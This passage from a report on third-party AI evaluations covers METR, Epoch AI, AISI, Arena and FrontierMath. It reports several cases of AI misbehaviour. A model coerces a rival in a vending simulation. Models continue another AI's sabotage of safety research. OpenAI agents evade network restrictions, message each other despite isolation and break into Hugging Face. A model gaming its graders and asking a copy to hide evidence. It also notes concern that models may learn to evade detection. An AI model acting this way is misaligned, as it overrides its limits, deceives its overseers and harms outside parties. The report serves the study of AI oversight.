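| METR (private), reported by The Decoder | May 2026 | Length of tasks the model can complete | 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) | No |
| Epoch AI (private) | 11 June 2026 | Exploiting software flaws | About 7 months ahead of the trend | No, though most of the scores behind it were public |
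| CAISI (government) | No result has come to light | | | |

The public learned most about Mythos Preview's hacking skills from Anthropic and AISI, a government institute. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had scored 67% on CyberGym. AISI added a longer and more realistic test, the 32-step attack it also used on GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

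Even some of AISI's findings may not have been new. Anthropic had already reported that, in an unnamed outside tester's work, the model completed a corporate network attack that no other frontier model had finished, but failed a simulation of industrial control systems. Both findings closely resemble AISI's, although Anthropic wrote that the network attack would take an expert over 10 hours and AISI estimated 20. If the tests were the same, AISI's report added the number of attempts, the scores of other models and a reason for the failure. The model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the industrial simulation, so the result doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial systems. According to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the version given to partners in April completed this simulation in three of 10 attempts.

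METR's time horizon estimate was new information, and it lets readers compare Mythos Preview with older models on one scale. But METR published it about a month after the announcement, and it described an early version of the model. METR could give only a minimum because it was reaching the limits of its test. METR's list of model evaluation reports has no entry for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had METR's findings before the release, so it could use them well before the public could.

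Epoch AI had also tested the model before release, but its main public contribution was to settle part of a debate. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that the confusion arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and because several benchmarks had become too easy to separate the best models.

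Epoch AI then combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Epoch AI also adjusted some scores for faulty questions, such as the roughly 5% of CyberGym tasks whose descriptions it considered too vague.

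Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, but Epoch AI found clear evidence only for exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so much of the rise could have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

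A company launching a model has little reason to draw attention to this distinction, so Epoch AI's analysis probably told readers something that Anthropic would not have. But the analysis depended on results that others had published. Epoch AI took scores from AISI's charts, developers' system cards and public leaderboards. It also checked with Irregular, a private company that builds hacking tests, that different developers' scores on one of its tests were comparable.

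### Private findings inside the developer's report

Anthropic published some outside findings on Mythos Preview in its card. Andon Labs, a private evaluator, tested an earlier version in a simulation in which AI models ran competing vending-machine businesses. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs found that version substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, the model made a rival dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to cut them off to dictate the rival's prices. Anthropic valued the result because its own testing in such settings was still limited, but it regretted being unable to give Andon Labs the final model.

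Another outside tester examined what the model did when an AI system had begun to undermine safety research earlier in the same task. An early version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it was disappointed by this weakness. Developers therefore sometimes report outside results that are unfavorable to their models.

The developer still controls what readers learn this way. Anthropic didn't name the tester behind the 12% figure, so readers can't judge its expertise or find out who funds it. Anthropic also didn't say who ran a test in which the model had to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine learning task. The model found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, assessed the model's welfare. The day after releasing the card, Anthropic corrected its account of the group's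 findings to match the latest version of the group's report.

Anthropic also drew on a private evaluator's work to measure its own models' progress. It adapted Epoch AI's method for combining many benchmarks into one score and applied it to data on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public dataset. Anthropic found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date it used to separate the two periods. It attributed the speed-up to human research rather than AI assistance. A count of outside evaluations would not include Epoch AI's contribution, because Anthropic made the estimate itself.

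### Six days at OpenAI

In an unplanned incident in July 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said it had realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and had then moved to contain them. Hugging Face and OpenAI thus established the basic facts without a private evaluator.

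OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the evaluators worked at the company for six days in July and August. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had shared over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal its answers.

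OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so it's hard to tell how much of this the company would have disclosed on its own. METR's judgement about the agents' aims is the clearest addition, because OpenAI had an interest in how people understood the attack and readers had reason to give an outsider's view more weight.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the investigators couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't repeat the situation to see how often it would act the same way. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so it was harder to check independently what the agents had reached. There was too much material to read by hand. At 10 seconds each, 70,000 messages or files would take one person about 24 eight-hour days. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Because of these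 limits, their findings are better evidence of what happened in this incident than of how likely another one is.

Earlier, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't know about and so couldn't have reported. OpenAI, by contrast, already held the evidence about the Hugging Face attack and could have published the same facts itself. The Anthropic exercise covered only a small part of the company's systems.

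### Which reports came first

METR often publishes its report on the day a model comes out, as it did for GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026). Its report on GPT-4o came almost three months after the model's release. A report published on release day reaches customers early, but it can influence the decision to release only if the developer has already seen the findings.

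METR, a private evaluator, published evaluations of Chinese models before CAISI did. It released its evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025 and of DeepSeek-R1 in March. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models after it took that name in June, so anyone who relied on CAISI alone would have waited months longer for an independent test.

The two organisations' reports also examined different topics. METR's evaluations measure how well models work autonomously. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found that they lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that censorship in the models could create risks for developers and consumers. CAISI's later report therefore added findings beyond METR's.

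METR's record also has a long gap, as it lists no model evaluation report between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview during that period. In those months METR wrote its *Frontier Risk Report* and carried out the assessment at Anthropic. A small organisation may have to choose between studying a few companies closely and reporting on each new model.

### Subjects that private evaluators rarely cover

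Coverage is uneven between developers. All 12 reports that METR produced in partnership with companies concern models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both, although xAI has also given METR access to its models, and Google and Meta took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives a reason for such gaps: evaluations happen mainly when companies agree to them or ask for them. The public may therefore know most about the companies that cooperate, even if other companies' models pose greater risks.

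Private evaluators also test some risks less than others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social problems such as addiction to AI. Most of the work by METR, SecureBio and Scale AI falls under the first two. An evaluator would need to examine a developer's security systems to test whether thieves could steal a model, and few developers have given outsiders that access. Social problems may take months to appear, and developers hold most of the data on how people use their products.

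In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it asked outside groups to test for hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The card has separate sections for outside tests of hacking, automated AI research and alignment, but none for weapons or manipulation. Security explains the gap on weapons better than the gap on manipulation. Tests of manipulation usually need human participants, which makes them difficult to complete when evaluators get only a week or two with a model.

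Hacking gets more attention, but the published tests still leave out important parts of it. Epoch AI found no benchmark still hard enough to measure how well the best models find flaws in source code. It had to use counts of recorded flaws instead, so it couldn't separate the model's skill from the extra money spent on searching. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI plans to build tests with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A private evaluator could do the same but would have to pay experts to build and maintain a defended network.

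## How far can the published results be trusted?

AISI disclosed that its simulated networks had no defenders, so readers knew what its result left out. Many results come with fewer warnings. A test may measure something other than the ability readers care about, the evaluator may have a stake in the outcome, and readers may lack the details they need to check the result. A poor test and a conflict of interest can each occur without the other.

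### What a single score leaves out

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things because each treats cheating differently. Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, which estimates how long a task the model completes within the rules. This may understate its ability, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives over 270 hours but credits the model with tasks it never solved. In one case METR describes, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests that would grade it, and a pass obtained that way is poor evidence of programming skill. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours but removes some of the most informative tasks.

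The confidence intervals don't account for the choice of how to treat cheating. The interval around the 11.3-hour figure runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the other two estimates both fall outside it. That interval describes the uncertainty that remains if METR's rule on cheating is the right one. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would think the measurement was more certain than METR did.

A model that cheats less won't necessarily be easier to assess. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report. The incidents included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests couldn't determine whether it had.

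The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, as it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

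| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings and different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by about 36 points. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

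Before Astra came out, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two features that prevent this, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

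Which score is more useful depends on the reader. OpenAI says the two features are standard in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so a customer choosing those products may care more about the higher score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same interface. This may still be unfair, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

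The percentage measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. People can solve all of them, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Many reports of the result left out these conditions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. They compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

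### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December.

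According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI then promoted o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. The public learned of OpenAI's sponsorship of the test at about the same time as the company announced the record.

Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. It later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. OpenAI would receive only the questions for that set of 50, which was still unfinished at the time.

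Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the sponsor either. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reported that most contractors seemed to believe the questions would stay private and only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI conceded that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have been more open with them.

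None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But outsiders couldn't rule it out from the published score, and the 50 held-out solutions offer only a rough check. A much higher score on the other 250 problems than on these 50, if they were similarly difficult, would suggest that a model had benefited from the solutions. At o3's success rate, however, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points, so a small advantage would go unnoticed.

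Epoch AI could test any company's models on the FrontierMath problems and publish the scores without OpenAI's approval, despite OpenAI's ownership of them. METR's agreement on Sol was stricter because OpenAI had to approve the text, a condition METR had also accepted for its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR stated this condition at the top of both reports. FrontierMath's first readers did not get a similar disclosure, although Epoch AI's current description of the benchmark states both OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of it.

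### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. Arena fits a statistical model to the votes and gives each AI model a score. On the conventional scale for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

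where R_A and R_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, while a lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Such selective publication inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good.

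Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena's leaderboard, without telling its staff, to see how much luck alone could change a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise.

That reply is correct, but it does little to defend the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the votes couldn't reliably rank the four models in between either.

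The two sides disagree more seriously about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to nothing as new votes came in.

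New votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, but the developer still keeps the version that voters like best. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. LMArena regards finding the better version as a real improvement, which is true if Arena's voters want the same things as other users, but otherwise the developer has just chosen a model that suits the test.

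Developers also receive data from Arena that they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would climb in the public ranking.

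One of the disputes is mostly about definitions. LMArena criticized Singh and colleagues for reporting that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The researchers counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, and the two groups add up to 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own business. The paper disclosed Cohere's role, and outsiders could use the published figures to test some of the claims on both sides.

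The leaderboard has since changed some of its practices. Under the policy Arena published on 30 April 2026, a model tested privately before release has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had effectively disappeared from the contests, though the official list contained only 47.

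But developers can still test several versions and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Arena's policy includes neither measure. It also doesn't commit Arena to disclosing how many versions a developer tried, so readers can't tell how many scores the developer passed over, though they can now see that a score may change.

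### Can readers repeat the test?

A reader who doubts a score needs to know how the evaluator obtained it. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* is an online collection of published AI test results that flags missing details. By 11 November 2026 it held 134,652 scores, counting each combination of model, benchmark and measure once. Third parties had reported 92% of them and developers 8%.

Those percentages don't contradict the earlier finding that developers ran 68% of the evaluations cited in system cards, because the two studies count different things. System cards contain the tests a developer chose to cite, while Evaluation Cards also draws on public leaderboards, where one organisation can produce thousands of scores by running the same test on many models. The 92% also includes academics, so it doesn't measure how much specialist evaluators contribute.

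In the same collection, 78% of results lack at least one detail of the test setup that should accompany them, most often the limit on the length of the model's answers or the settings that control how it chooses its words. This percentage counts each combination of model, benchmark, benchmark subset and measure as one result. The 134,652 total counts results differently, and the coalition gives no total for these combinations, so multiplying the two figures would not give a reliable number of incomplete results.

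When a record is missing a detail, someone using it can't run the same test again, but the score may still be correct. The evaluator may also have published the detail, because the collection gathers much of its data automatically and may not have picked up everything in the original report.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) described an earlier and smaller version of the collection, in which 96.5% of 50,461 scores lacked at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. The collection changed in the meantime, so the fall to 78% isn't evidence that reporting improved. In the earlier version, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers' contained none.

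Few scores have a second source. In that earlier version, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for how many questions each test had. Others could come from differences in setup, like those between Astra's two scores. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the setup details.

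Some results are published without even the size of the test. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, searched Astra's system card for the method behind Astra's score on an internal test of false statements. The card didn't say how many questions the test contained.

### The price of secret questions

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret, so that developers can't train on them, can still publish almost everything else about the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which describes the current version of the benchmark, gives the exact prompt, the software the model may use and the limit of 1 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each problem. It also links to 12 sample problems from the full benchmark. Outsiders can judge the procedure from this, but they can't check the answers to the other problems.

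Secrecy may also change what a test rewards. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, explored this in a simulated market. Six imaginary developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, alongside an evaluator, a regulator, funders and news media. Each developer's model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark gives these areas different weights. Apart from random noise, a model's score is

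s = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₆w₆

where each c is the model's ability in an area and each w is the weight that the benchmark gives to it.

Developers never see the exact weights. They infer them from their past scores and adjust their spending, so they tend to improve what the benchmarks reward. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others. Customers consider scores when they choose a model, but their satisfaction depends on how well it does what they need. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched best.

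They then compared a market with only public benchmarks to one with only private benchmarks. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine and widened it on four.

The gap could widen because, in the simulation, private questions give the six areas slightly different weights from public ones. The public clinical benchmark gives knowledge a weight of 0.65. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reasoning has the remaining 0.35 and that a model's ability is 0.5 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning. Its public score is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. If the private version gives both areas a weight of 0.5, the score rises to 0.65. This increase comes from giving more weight to reasoning, where the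 model was already strong, with no improvement in its clinical work or its customers' satisfaction.

When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only how private results were reported, the consistent pattern disappeared. The pattern therefore comes from the shift in weights. It is partly a consequence of how they built the simulation, because they chose the benchmarks' weights and the direction of the shifts. Nobody has established that any real benchmark's hidden questions reward different abilities from its public ones.

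The results also depend on other choices. When the researchers put a test of expert knowledge among the first benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who cared most about safety, the results for four of the 13 benchmarks reversed. The simulation calculated satisfaction from a formula and let no developer enter or leave the market. For these reasons, Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions about a real market.

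An evaluator could check whether models that score equally well on a benchmark's public questions score differently on its hidden ones. If they do, the hidden questions may be testing different skills. Training on the public questions could produce the same pattern, so the evaluator would also have to examine which skills each set requires.

### Who can correct a mistake?

FrontierMath's secret problems also contained many errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version with 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer in total. The errors therefore affected 42% of the original 350 problems.

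Errors on this scale can change what a score means. If every error had caused Epoch AI to mark correct answers wrong, a perfect model could have scored at most 58% on the old set. The true effect was probably smaller, since some errors may not have changed whether an answer was marked correct. Scores from the two versions still aren't directly comparable.

Epoch AI handled the correction well. It warned readers before it had a replacement, gave the number of changes and kept the old version available. But many of the problems had been in use since late 2024, and expert mathematicians had vetted them. Outsiders couldn't have found most of the errors because the problems were secret, so the correction depended on Epoch AI's willingness to look for them. METR also revised its published time horizons in March 2026. ARC Prize decided to publish two scores, which gives readers better information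 about results that had depended on one harness.

Some changes to published figures are harder to trace. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Fortune had to compare archived copies of the post to find the changes, whereas Epoch AI recorded its corrections in a dated list.

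An evaluator with many corrections on record can look less reliable than one with none. CAISI has published so few of its evaluations that outsiders have had little to correct. The mistakes found in FrontierMath suggest that even careful experts can make many errors in a hard test. CAISI's unpublished tests may be excellent, but nobody outside government and the developers concerned can find out whether they contain similar errors.

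A developer that receives CAISI's findings can dispute a result that makes its model look too dangerous, but it has less reason to point out an error that makes the model look safe. Officials in other agencies may catch some of these errors, but a private evaluator with its own results for the same model hasn't seen CAISI's findings and can't compare the two.

Critics can challenge published results whoever runs the test, as the companies did when they objected to the GAO's chatbot study. Outsiders can't correct the scores that Arena gives developers in private any more than they can correct CAISI's unpublished findings.

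## Who learns of the results, and who acts on them?

Critics can challenge a published result only if they hear of it, and readers who do hear of it may still misunderstand it or do nothing about it. Suppose an investor reads that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours. To understand the figure, the investor has to know that METR measured it mostly on software tasks, that the model fails about half of tasks of that length, and that the margin of error is very wide. The investor acts on the figure only if it changes a decision. A long list of published reports is therefore not evidence that anyone used them.

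In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, customers see scores on leaderboards and in the news, and weigh the leaderboards against their own experience. Regulators can't observe a model's abilities directly, so they rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and press coverage. Funders look at scores, sales, incidents and the tone of the news. These are assumptions of the simulation, so they don't measure how many people each source reaches.

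The table below shows how results reach eight audiences. The fourth column is a judgement based on published cases, because nobody has counted whose results each audience sees.

| Audience | How results usually arrive | What often drops out | Whose results arrive | Evidence of reach or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | News and social media | Success rates, margins of error, the kind of task | Government and private | No survey of awareness or understanding has come to light |
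| Press | Evaluators' websites, developers' launch posts, other outlets | The conditions of the test | Government and private | Many individual stories, but no overall count |
| Legislators | Reports they request, advocacy, news | The limits of the test | Government and private | A promised Senate hearing |
| Executive agencies | Briefings from government testers, published reports | Hidden from outsiders | Mainly government | Mostly hidden from outsiders |
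| Businesses that buy AI | Leaderboards, paid tests, news | How far the test resembles their own work | Mainly private | Vals AI's reported sales growth |
| Investors | METR's chart, news | Margins of error | Mainly private | Press accounts, but no measure of trading |
| Researchers | Technical reports, code and data | Secret questions | Government and private, but little from CAISI | Independent re-analyses |
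| Developers | Findings shared before publication | Little | Government and private | Specific public responses to 25 of 179 serious findings |

Figures that seem to show how many people evaluation results reach often measure something else. For example, the 2 million Arena contests that Singh and colleagues studied show how much people voted, but not how many customers consulted the ranking before choosing a model. There is also no known count of how often hearings, laws or official reports cite AI evaluations.

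### How METR's chart travelled

METR's time-horizon chart is the best-known product of any private evaluator, and METR has taken trouble to explain it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, says that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times used to measure difficulty assume someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an employee who already knew the code would probably need less time.

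The page also carries a warning not to treat the chart as a complete record of the best models. After the page's 8 May 2026 update, METR still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Someone who saw only a screenshot would not know these models were missing.

In January 2026, METR published a list by one of the chart's main authors of common ways the chart is misread (METR, 2026). Time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author also warned that a company can't hand over every task shorter than a model's time horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

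A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. For example, if a model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and the steepness b in METR's logistic curve is set to 1 for illustration, the model would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks but 98% of the time only on tasks of about 49 minutes. Even the 49-minute figure would be a guess. The author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, while the original paper had only about 170 tasks in total.

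Few of these warnings accompanied the chart when people shared it. Witkin says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposted screenshots of it on X. He quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for forecasting very capable AI. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson repeated the remark in his own list of misunderstandings.

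Press coverage of METR's next update shows which caveats journalists report. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests included much longer tasks and some that required judgement. In one test, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful.

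Two days later, Faisal (2026) reported the update on the technology site Paktechstan in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The rest of the headline reads "still fails the judgment test", so the article kept METR's distinction between kinds of task. But neither the headline nor the opening paragraph gave a success rate. If the week refers to the 50% horizon, as figures from METR's chart usually do, the model would fail about half of the tasks that take a person a week.

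Like Faisal's article, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the weakness in judgement in its headline and left the success rate out of its explanation of the chart. Both articles relied on other news outlets (The Information for Faisal, MIT Technology Review for Newsroom America), so their readers got METR's findings third-hand. Two articles are too few to show what most coverage did, but they suggest that a caveat about the kind of task makes a better story than one about probability.

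Data from real work suggest how misleading the shortened version can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents' success rate therefore falls to half at a task length of no more than about four hours, a tenth of a 40-hour week. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code. OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's self-contained ones, so these figures don't refute METR's. But someone who read only the headline wouldn't know about that difference and so wouldn't expect the gap.

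Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam got the forecast figures by converting models' scores on a separate index into METR's units, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the forecasts than against METR's own measurements.

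The chart shows the speed of progress more reliably than any one model's position. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope, and an outside check largely supports this advice. METR had treated the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

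Even the slope of the time-horizon chart needs careful reading, because a straight line could conceal a change in how fast models' underlying ability is growing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how a task's difficulty for AI grows with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold and look the same size on the chart.

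There is much better evidence that forecasters and commentators use the chart than that it has affected a law or an official decision. Fox wrote partly to advise policymakers, but that doesn't show that they use the chart.

### Investors and buyers

The Indian Express describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or accelerating. The article repeats the claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market, and calls this perhaps only a slight exaggeration. The claim is an impression of how much investors talk about the chart, and no study seems to have measured whether they trade on it.

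Because METR dates its updates, researchers could compare AI companies' share prices just before and after each one, as Xia did with credit downgrades. But many updates come close to a model's launch, which could itself move prices. Claude Mythos Preview would be a cleaner case, since METR added it to the chart a month after Anthropic announced it, but one update would be too little to separate METR's effect from other news.

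Poorly supported statistics can reach investors. Wiblin (2026) discusses an August 2025 claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, which he calls a myth. Forbes, Axios and the Harvard Business Review repeated it, and Wiblin says it contributed to a selloff on the Nasdaq. The claim was about business results rather than the capabilities of a frontier model, but many of the same outlets also report evaluators' scores.

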